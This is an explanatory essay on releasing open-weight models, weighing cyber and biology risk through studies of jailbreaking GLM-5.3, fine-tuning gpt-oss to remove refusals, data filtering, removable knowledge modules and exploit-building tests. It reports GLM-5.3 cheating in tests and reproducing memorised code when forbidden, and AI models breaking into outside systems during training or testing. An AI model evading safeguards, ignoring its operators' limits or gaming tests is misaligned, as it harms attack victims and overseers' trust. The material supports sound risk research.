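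Safeguards on newer models have done no better at preventing hacking. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported in September 2026 that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

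Deciding which hacking requests a model should refuse is hard because a defender testing a patch and an attacker may ask for exactly the same program. A developer that keeps the weights closed can check who is asking, but a downloaded model's refusals can depend only on the conversation, where the user can lie.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by removing its refusals or by adding abilities it lacked. Removing refusals takes little effort, but it can only expose abilities the model already has. Adding abilities takes good training data, computing and skill, and it may not work. A developer that tests only the finished model, with its refusals intact, learns little about how dangerous either change could make it.

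Wallace and colleagues tried to measure both effects before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They simulated a skilled team with millions of dollars to spend on computing that could do a lot of further training but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. For this they used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software.

For biology, they trained the model on specialist data and on searching the web. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. The model could use a command line and a browser, but they blocked every site they could find that contained solutions. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3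 without refusals to approximate what a determined user might get out of it.

| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that papers tend to omit | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
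| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

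Much of the improvement in biology came from exposing abilities the model already had. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. On the Gryphon test, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically to find mistakes in lab protocols.

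The hacking tests come closer to isolating gains in ability. The original gpt-oss never refused them, so only new ability could raise its score, and OpenAI's training added very little. The fine-tuned model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

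OpenAI also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps. Neither these methods nor repeated attempts raised its score by more than four points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws might tolerate that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

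Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not significantly advance them, and that its marginal risk was small. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The fine-tuned model also performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

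They also set out a number of limits:

- Their training data was fairly small, and their tools were simple.
- They did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have taught the model more than reinforcement learning did.
- Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error several points wide.
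- Scores do not capture how easy a model is to run or fine-tune.
- They did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, and so underestimated what those models could do.

The last of these makes gpt-oss look worse beside the other open models, so correcting it would strengthen the case for release. Correcting most of the others would weaken it. OpenAI also assumed a smaller budget for its hypothetical attacker than the worst case. Cursor's training of Composer 2 would cost roughly $24 million at the prices used earlier, so a company, let alone a government, can spend more than that attacker.

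### What has changed since August 2025

All the models in that comparison are now old. GLM-5.2 is about level with a closed model released four months after gpt-oss, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in preliminary hacking tests. Releasing a model at the level of gpt-oss today adds even less to what people can already download. A model near the frontier can no longer compare favourably with o3, and a favourable comparison with the latest open models is much weaker evidence that releasing it is safe. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and wanted developers to consider absolute risk too.

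The hacking result is probably the most out of date. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Developers have since worked hard on these general weaknesses because they also ruin ordinary programming tasks. GLM-5.2's progress through AISI's simulated company network suggests that this work has helped, although that network is not one of OpenAI's five, so the scores aren't comparable.

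After GLM-5.3, no one can assume that further training adds little hacking ability, even if an outsider would find that ability harder to add than Z.ai did. To learn what its model could do after further training, a developer has to repeat the worst-case training on that model, as Thinking Machines did in 2026, rather than rely on the gpt-oss result.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

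Because users can easily remove a model's refusals, a more promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of its training data. The developer runs an automatic classifier over the data and discards documents on subjects such as hazardous virology. If someone later removes the refusals, the model will comply with requests about the subject but lack the knowledge to fulfill them.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this on a small model with 254 million weights. They trained versions of it on English Wikipedia with and without the biology articles, then fine-tuned those trained without biology to measure how much text it took to match an ordinary model. They also tested unlearning, in which a developer trains a model on everything and then tries to suppress one subject.

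| Method | Text needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |

Filtering therefore held out about seven times as long as unlearning. But the model did relearn the subject. By the rule of thumb used for Composer 2, the longest of these fine-tuning runs takes:

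6 × 254 million × 92 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

One H100 could do that in about six minutes at the speed assumed earlier, or in an hour at a tenth of that speed. A frontier model would take far more computing, but for a model this small the main obstacle is collecting 92 million tokens of relevant text. General biology text is easy to collect, but the rare material that developers worry about most is presumably much harder.

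Deciding which training data to discard is also difficult. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology, built by O'Brien and colleagues, that caught 98% of the harmful documents. But only 44% of the documents it flagged were harmful, and the filter removed over 8% of the training data. A looser filter keeps more useful science but lets more harmful material through, and larger models can learn a subject from fewer examples.

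OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, after training both not to refuse. The halving made no clear difference to their biology scores. This shows that a developer can't assume a partial filter has worked without testing it. It doesn't show that filtering fails, because gpt-oss was still trained on a great many biology papers and the two models may have differed in other ways.

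Even perfect filtering of the training data can't stop a user from pasting a paper into the conversation or connecting the model to a search engine, and a model that reasons well may be able to use that information. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser because browsing had previously improved its models' scores on biology tests substantially. Filtering should therefore hinder a novice who doesn't know what to look for more than an expert who already has the papers. It offers little protection against hacking, because a developer can't remove the relevant skills without making the model worse at programming.

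### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to make the weights hard to retrain. In one version, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that later fine-tuning recovers less of what was removed. If this worked reliably, a developer could train on everything, remove the dangerous part afterward and publish the result.

Ordinary unlearning is a poor starting point for safeguards that must survive fine-tuning. Besides the model that relearned biology from 13 million tokens, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a different unlearning method on a model with 800 million weights. The model at first seemed to have lost its knowledge of the chosen subjects, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens restored most of it, so the method had hidden the knowledge more than erased it.

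Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites work on tamper-resistant safeguards for open weights and on unlearning meant to survive kinds of fine-tuning that its designers did not anticipate. Surviving unanticipated fine-tuning is the more important aim, because an attacker with a private copy can keep trying different methods, including ones the developer never simulated. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the field would probably still need to develop ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. A developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model shouldn't count on such training yet.

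Tamper resistance offers even less protection when the user supplies the information. A model that keeps its general ability to read and reason can use a document the user gives it, without any change to its weights.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Roland and colleagues, who work mainly at AE Studio, with collaborators at Anthropic, avoid the problem of extracting knowledge that has spread through the whole network. Their method, called GRAM, gives the network a large core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Training then works as follows:

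1. When the model reads ordinary text, training updates the core, sometimes with one of the modules switched on so that the core learns to work either way.
2. When it reads virology, training always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time.
3. Virology therefore collects mostly in its own module.
4. To remove the subject, the developer deletes the module.

A closed lab could serve one such model to everybody and switch on the virology module only for approved biologists, but an open developer would have to delete the module before publishing the model because users could switch it back on.

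The main experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The 800-million-weight model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each subject. Deleting the module for a subject made the model about as bad at that subject as one trained on filtered data, while preserving nearly all of its general ability. The developer needs only one training run, whereas filtering requires training a separate model for every combination of subjects the developer wants to offer.

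GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues scored each model's knowledge of a subject by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same level, so 1 means the model knows as much as the fully trained ordinary model and 0 means it knows nothing. When only half of the training data had labels, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were not supposed to know, and GRAM scored 0.60. Once labelled examples have taught a module about virology, knowledge from unlabelled virology text seems to be stored there too. A score of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, although in small models a good part of it reflects general language skill.

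GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. But the attack was weak, using the same half a million tokens as the attack on unlearning, little more than 1% of the original model's training data on each subject. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more data or computing power should be able to recover some of the ability, even from a model trained on filtered data.

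They repeated the test on models with up to 5 billion weights, and the larger ones resisted fine-tuning better, which is encouraging. But they kept the fine-tuning set the same size while the training data grew, so the attack became weaker relative to the model. Someone attacking a frontier model would also have far more than the half a million tokens used here.

Shilov and colleagues ran a harder test on their small Wikipedia model, which they trained with a related method that reserves some of the network's existing parts for biology instead of adding modules. The model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as a model trained on the most strictly filtered data. The method slowed general training by about 6%. In tests on even smaller models, less of the unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the network as model size increased.

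These methods haven't been tested under the conditions of a real release. Any developer would do a lot of post-training before releasing a model, and Roland and colleagues don't know how that would affect the separation. They measured how well their models predict text, which usually tracks ability but doesn't directly measure whether a model can plan an experiment or break into a network. Some dangerous skills may also overlap too much with useful ones to separate cleanly, which is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for virology. Deleting a module, like filtering, also doesn't stop a model from using papers that the user supplies.

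The basic technique also runs on somewhat larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) applied it to models with up to 32 billion weights, which its developers believed was the largest use so far. But that work dealt with unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge, and it added the removable parts to models that had already finished pretraining. The leading open-weight models have at least twenty times as many weights as the largest model it used. In a convincing test, developers would delete a module from a model close to that size, after full post-training, and a skilled team with a web browser and several million dollars would then try to get the knowledge back.

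## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

No developer has yet shown that it can publish a highly capable model and reliably keep dangerous skills out of it, so the effect of a release depends partly on whether attackers or defenders make better use of those skills. The signatories of the July industry letter expect defenders to do so. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that flaws are found sooner when many people can look for them.

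In his post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei doesn't claim that broad access will help attackers more than defenders, but he thinks this is at least as likely as the reverse. The letter makes a general claim that defenders gain more, so one important field where attackers gain more would be enough to refute it, and Amodei suggests biology. Even if he is right about biology, the question would remain open for computer security, where most of the evidence comes from.

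Attackers and defenders can both already use closed models, so publishing weights matters most to people who can't get what they want from a closed model. These include defenders whom vetting programmes miss or whose requests filters block, and attackers who don't want a company reading their requests.

### Repair time, cost and the number of defenders

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. A company that finds the flaw before releasing its software can fix it before any users are exposed. After release, the company has to write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only some machines to remain unpatched.

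A simple sum shows how the same model can help both sides and still leave users worse off. The numbers are invented. Suppose a company publishes a fix, users take 20 days on average to install it, and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. Most users are safe in time. Now give both sides a capable model. The company gets the update to users in 12 days, and attackers need only two:

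exposure = 12 − 2 = 10 days

The model sped up nearly all of the attackers' work but only part of the defenders', because a hospital still has to test an update and interrupt its work to install it.

For Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each took less than two days, and the fastest took 12 hours. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Firefox now updates every week, so a fix published the day after one update could wait six days for the next, which would leave an attacker with this model at least four days to use the attack.

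Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A newcomer would pay more, since Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. It spent about the same on Google's Chrome without success, though Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster, which would shorten the exposure whatever models attackers have. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that efforts to keep models away from bad actors will draw money and attention from this kind of work.

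More defenders help only if they can act on what they find. A volunteer with GLM-5.3 may discover a flaw in the software that a power company runs, but only the company can install the fix. This is why the balance between attackers and defenders varies so much across computer security. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, looked across the field and found many answers to whether AI favours attack or defence. Its researcher Andrew Lohn thinks the deeper threat is attackers that can adapt and work at large scale, because they strain "defense in depth", the practice of putting several barriers in an intruder's way.

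### How good GLM-5.3 is at attacks

In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026), in a post for the hosting company Donweb. If both models had 410 attempts, the success rates were about 12% and 14%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, but added that the same ability could help defenders.

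Anthropic has several interests in this result. GLM-5.3 competes with Claude, and the finding supports Anthropic's policy of vetting users. Companies that fear attacks may also buy more AI for defence. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, expect AI labs to earn more than $50 billion from this demand in 2027, and accuse them of "creating the disease, and selling the vaccine". Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to investors, so it also has an interest in a dramatic story. On the other hand, a company guided only by sales would be unlikely to publicise that a free model nearly matches its restricted one.

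Two government bodies also rate GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities highly. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither finding shows how GLM-5.3 would perform against a well-defended target.

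The security company Irregular came closer to that with 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. "At least once" is a generous standard for an intruder who may get only one chance before being noticed, but a reasonable one for a criminal group that attacks hundreds of companies and needs only a few attacks to succeed.

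Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill came from memory. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they reviewed, it had drawn on code it remembered from training, as closed models also do. GLM-5.3 may therefore do worse on a company's private software than on a test built from public code. But many real systems run public code, and the model's memory of that code can help an attacker.

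GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. This is a problem mainly for defenders, who have to run an agent on their own systems and need it to stay within its limits. Attackers have much less to lose because they are working on somebody else's network.

### What defenders have found with it

Z.ai's main evidence that openness helps defenders is a list of flaws that its models found. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network software. Some of the flaws are about 40 years old. The article describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, whereas Axios reported more than 1,000 as critical or high, a much stronger claim. Neither report includes how many of the flaws maintainers have confirmed or fixed.

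The number of reported flaws can fall sharply when someone checks them. noze points out that in the paper behind the CyberGym test, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws, or 1.2%. Reviewers of Anthropic's open-source scan confirmed about 91% of the serious flaws they checked. Applied to Z.ai's list, the lower rate would leave 29 real flaws and the higher one about 2,200. Neither rate transfers well, since a crash is a much cruder signal than a written report, and Z.ai may have checked its findings carefully. But until maintainers' fixes are counted, the list is weak evidence that the model has made anyone safer.

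Even if every entry in Z.ai's first list is real, the list supports using capable models for defence, which nobody in this dispute opposes, more than it supports letting everyone download them. Z.ai compiled the list before it published GLM-5.3's weights, and a developer can scan other people's software with a model it keeps private, as Anthropic did.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in is better evidence for open weights, because American models had refused to help. The Firefox experiment also led to a repair. The attacks on the latest versions relied partly on a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The letter's signatories hope that many people looking for flaws will get them fixed in this way, although Epoch's researchers had a large budget and Mozilla had the staff to respond quickly.

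### Whether anyone can see the attacker

Joshua Saxe argued in June, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that the records kept by closed services had helped to restrain attackers. Somebody with a fake account might talk a model past its refusals, but defenders could still find that person's targets, techniques and aims in the provider's logs afterwards. GLM-5.2 removed that risk for attackers because a group could run it privately on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Saxe expected a black market in hosting such models to emerge. He thought the models would help criminals with much more than break-ins, including writing malicious software and keeping up long-running scams with very little human supervision.

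One of Saxe's readers replied that large models are still hard to set up, and that renting one from a hosting company puts the user under monitoring again. Hosts differ in how much they monitor. The notes to Lambert's October podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), link to two services that openly offer models with the refusals removed. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's, and no provider's safeguards intervened. They had presented the work as a security exercise, but they say their activity otherwise looked exactly like a real attack.

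People have misused closed models as well. Saxe cites Anthropic's own accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude, including what Anthropic called the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. But counting known cases would be misleading, because Anthropic could write those accounts only by seeing what its customers were doing, and nobody could do the same for a private copy of GLM-5.2.

Logs are also less useful if nobody reads them in time. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was training them, and the affair unfolded over many weeks, according to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*. Claude models entered outside companies' systems in four tests because a testing partner had mistakenly connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed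 one of the four, which took place in January and came to light only in August. These cases show that a company can hold the evidence for months without noticing it, though they were accidents by developers and don't show what criminals do with closed models.

But Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. No one could do that for a model that people run on their own machines. So Saxe's argument is strong on investigating attacks afterwards but weaker on stopping them as they happen.

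Saxe wants many more defenders, and the companies that build security products, to have the best closed models, even if some attackers get access too. If an attacker is going to use a frontier model anyway, he would rather it be one whose owner monitors its use. He doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights, which he thinks it is too late to prevent.

### Attacks so far, and what a quiet month shows

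In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This is probably the best-known case that people link to open models, but the link is weak. An agent is the software around a model, and open-source agent software can send requests to either an open or a closed model. The attack also took place before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

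A case two months later involved ransomware, in which criminals steal or lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The gang's affiliates used AI to carry out intrusions against an estimated 62 organisations, with a person approving the steps, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). Investigators learned this from systems that the criminals had left exposed, so more careful criminals would have revealed less.

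Nathan Lambert's 6 October post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, argued that GLM-5.3 had by all measures reached the level of Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence of any great change. Warnings of crippling attacks therefore looked likely to prove wrong. He also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more incidents, but they would have been an acceleration of existing trends.

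The claim about April doesn't follow from what happened in September. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had received more than four months of warnings and Project Glasswing repairs. Maintainers had still left many flaws unfixed, but software would have been more vulnerable to an attacker in April.

How much a quiet month shows depends on how soon the harm would have become visible. Suppose somebody starts out thinking it equally likely that GLM-5.3 will lead to serious attacks or that it won't (again, the numbers are invented). If it does, there is a 20% chance that the public will hear of an attack linked to the model within six weeks. If it doesn't, there is still a 2% chance of a false report. After six weeks without news, the probability that the model is causing serious harm is:

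(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 45%

The absence of known attacks so far has lowered this person's estimate from 50% to 45%. If the chance of a known attack within six months is 70% when the warnings are right and 5% when they are wrong, six months without one would lower the estimate from 50% to 24%. Private copies slow this learning because there is no provider to trace an attack to the model. Lambert was right that the forecasts can be tested, but he judged them very early.

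The quiet ended on 17 October, when attackers began trying to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large part of the web. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger take over a server. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that patches arrived four days later and that mass attacks followed shortly afterwards, helped by the many servers that run outdated versions. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China used AI in taking full control of 25 servers and breaking into a network tied to the US government. Intruders also reached password data and login secrets at a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N.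 Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes how AI helped both researchers to show that the flaws were exploitable and defenders to test the repairs. As a precaution, operators switched off many of the websites that went offline on 21 October, so the scale of the shutdown doesn't show how many sites attackers entered.

People began to call the month "Black October", and Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, presented its incidents as a sign that AI had given attackers an advantage. By the end of November, Nanos and colleagues could list a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several technology companies. Their list also included several outages that followed botched upgrades, so defenders caused some of the damage by rushing.

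Attributing any of this to open weights requires knowing which models the attackers used. The label "AI-assisted" covers attacks with Claude or GPT-5.5 as well as attacks with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. The events of October are good evidence that models with these skills make more than a little difference, but they are weak evidence of how much would have changed if Z.ai had kept its weights private. Incident investigators could help by publicly naming the model whenever they can identify it.

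Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it", and notes that he isn't a security expert. He now thinks "fine" was a poor word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He points out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page. He takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is coping, though it could equally be a sign that the system is close to its limit.

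Ament and colleagues thought from early test results that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Its weights were due out in early November, so GLM-5.3 may already be the wrong model to watch.

### Biology

Amodei's example of a field that favours attackers looks quite different from software when the same considerations are set side by side:

| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
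| Repair | Days to months, and one fix can reach every user online | Often years to design, test, make and distribute a vaccine |
| Who can defend | Anyone who maintains or runs the software | Mainly governments, drug companies and health services |
| What an attack needs | Computing and some skill | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| Where defenders might see it | Providers' logs, network traffic | Orders for DNA and equipment, and later the patients |

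Slow repair and the small number of capable defenders both favour the attacker. Many independent biologists with a good model could each suggest a vaccine, but somebody would still have to run the trials and build the factories. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, as the best case, and describes even that as taking several years. Regulators approved the first vaccines in under a year, but reaching most of the world's population took far longer.

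The need for laboratory work favours defenders against biological attacks, at least for now. CSET notes that the link between training an AI and using it is unusually close in computer security, since everything happens on computers. A model can try an exploit and learn within seconds whether it worked. A biological experiment may take days or weeks and can fail for undocumented reasons. Models should therefore improve more slowly at biological attacks than they have at hacking, and advice from a model won't by itself give a novice the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

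Recent experience supports the first part of Amodei's worry, that defence is slow. The second part, that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, is a conjecture about future models, and he words it as a worry. Researchers can't ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter, and the direct evidence consists mostly of test scores. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss relied largely on harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered many sensitive biology questions, but that doesn't show anyone could act on the answers.

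The absence of attacks is even weaker evidence of safety for biological attacks than for computer security. If the chance of a successful AI-assisted biological attack were 1% a year, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. Such a risk could still justify a great deal of caution.

The letter's argument about numbers is also weaker in biology. Hundreds of thousands of software defenders are outside any vetting programme, whereas few organisations can make a vaccine or run a quarantine, and they are easy to identify. A developer could give most of them an unfiltered model without publishing it. Researchers outside those organisations would not get the model, particularly in countries that an American or Chinese company is unwilling to approve, and their laboratories may be the first to encounter a new disease.

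## Whether restriction can hold when other developers release

A developer can give an unfiltered model to vaccine makers and withhold it from attackers, but this works only until another developer publishes the weights of a similar model. The benefit of restricting access therefore depends on how long that takes and on what defenders do in the meantime.

A company behind the frontier achieves very little by withholding its weights, since attackers can already download an equally good model. A company at the frontier achieves more, though it can't keep an ability from attackers forever. If the leading labs withhold the weights of each new model, attackers who rely on downloads will keep trailing defenders who have access to the best closed models. AISI put that lag at four to seven months for hacking, and there would be no lag if the leading labs released all their weights immediately.

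### A head start of 143 days

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, as IT之家 reported, defenders had this long:

23 (April) + 31 (May) + 30 (June) + 31 (July) + 28 (August) = 143 days

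If the other reported date, 25 August, is right, the head start was 140 days. Either way, it was shorter than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected other companies to take to develop comparable models.

Few defenders had the whole period. The first Glasswing partners did, but the roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had 87 days. The scheme that lets individual maintainers apply for Mythos models began in October, more than a month after attackers could download GLM-5.3.

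Defenders also need much of the time for repairs. Suppose a maintainer takes the full 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing a flaw, and users take another 30 days to install the fix (the 30 is invented). To protect users by 28 August, somebody had to report the flaw within:

143 − 90 − 30 = 23 days

That means by 30 April. If the maintainer needs only two weeks, the deadline moves to 15 July:

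143 − 14 − 30 = 99 days

Faster repairs therefore more than quadruple the useful part of the same head start. A government can also arrange them more easily than a longer delay, since it can pay maintainers in its own country but usually can't tell a foreign developer when to publish.

Defenders have a mixed record of using the time. By 22 May, 45 days in, maintainers had patched about a seventh of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and VulnCheck couldn't confirm Anthropic's later count of fixes. Mozilla used its access well, yet Epoch's researchers could still attack new Firefox versions with GLM-5.3 in the autumn. A head start helps defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but it helps much less with the flaws that programmers add in each new version, or with the days between publishing a fix and delivering it.

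Counting patches can't show how much safer users became, because some flaws matter more than others and many users never update. A better test would be to run GLM-5.3 against the April versions of 100 widely used programs and then against the late-August versions. Suppose it breaks into 40 of the April versions and 25 of the August ones, and half of each program's users have updated (again, the numbers are invented). The average number of these programs in which a user is exposed is then:

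0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 40 = 32.5

The software improved by more than a third, but users' exposure fell by only 19%. Researchers could also compare organisations that had early access with similar ones that didn't. If both groups suffered equally in the October attacks, early access probably did little to protect its recipients, although the patches they shared may have helped everyone.

### The June access order

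The US government tried a blunter restriction on Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

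Anthropic said officials had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It called the method narrow and believed the same method would unlock similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

The order lasted less than three weeks. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls on Fable had also been lifted. Anthropic promised to let federal testers examine its frontier models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak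 severity.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, though other sources date the release to 16 June. Z.ai advertised it as a model any company could download and run, regardless of borders. Within days, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese lab Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to American policy. That may be true of the timing and the advertising, but training a model takes longer than a few days, so the models themselves would presumably have been released anyway.

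GLM-5.2 also didn't cancel out the order's effect on attackers. In CAISI's test of building browser attacks, it scored well under half of what Mythos Preview did. An attacker who lost access to a jailbroken Fable 5 could not have replaced it with GLM-5.2, but could perhaps have used GPT-5.5 if Anthropic was right about the method. For ordinary customers, GLM-5.2 was a much better substitute, and Washington could not switch it off. The order therefore brought a brief and uncertain gain in security while giving law-abiding foreign customers a strong reason to move to Chinese models.

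Graylin and Rosenwasser add that such a ban locks most of the leading labs' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. They probably overstate the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or lawful residents, whom the export rules do not count as foreign.

### Why export law reaches closed models more easily

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied mainly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights. Commerce has previously said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

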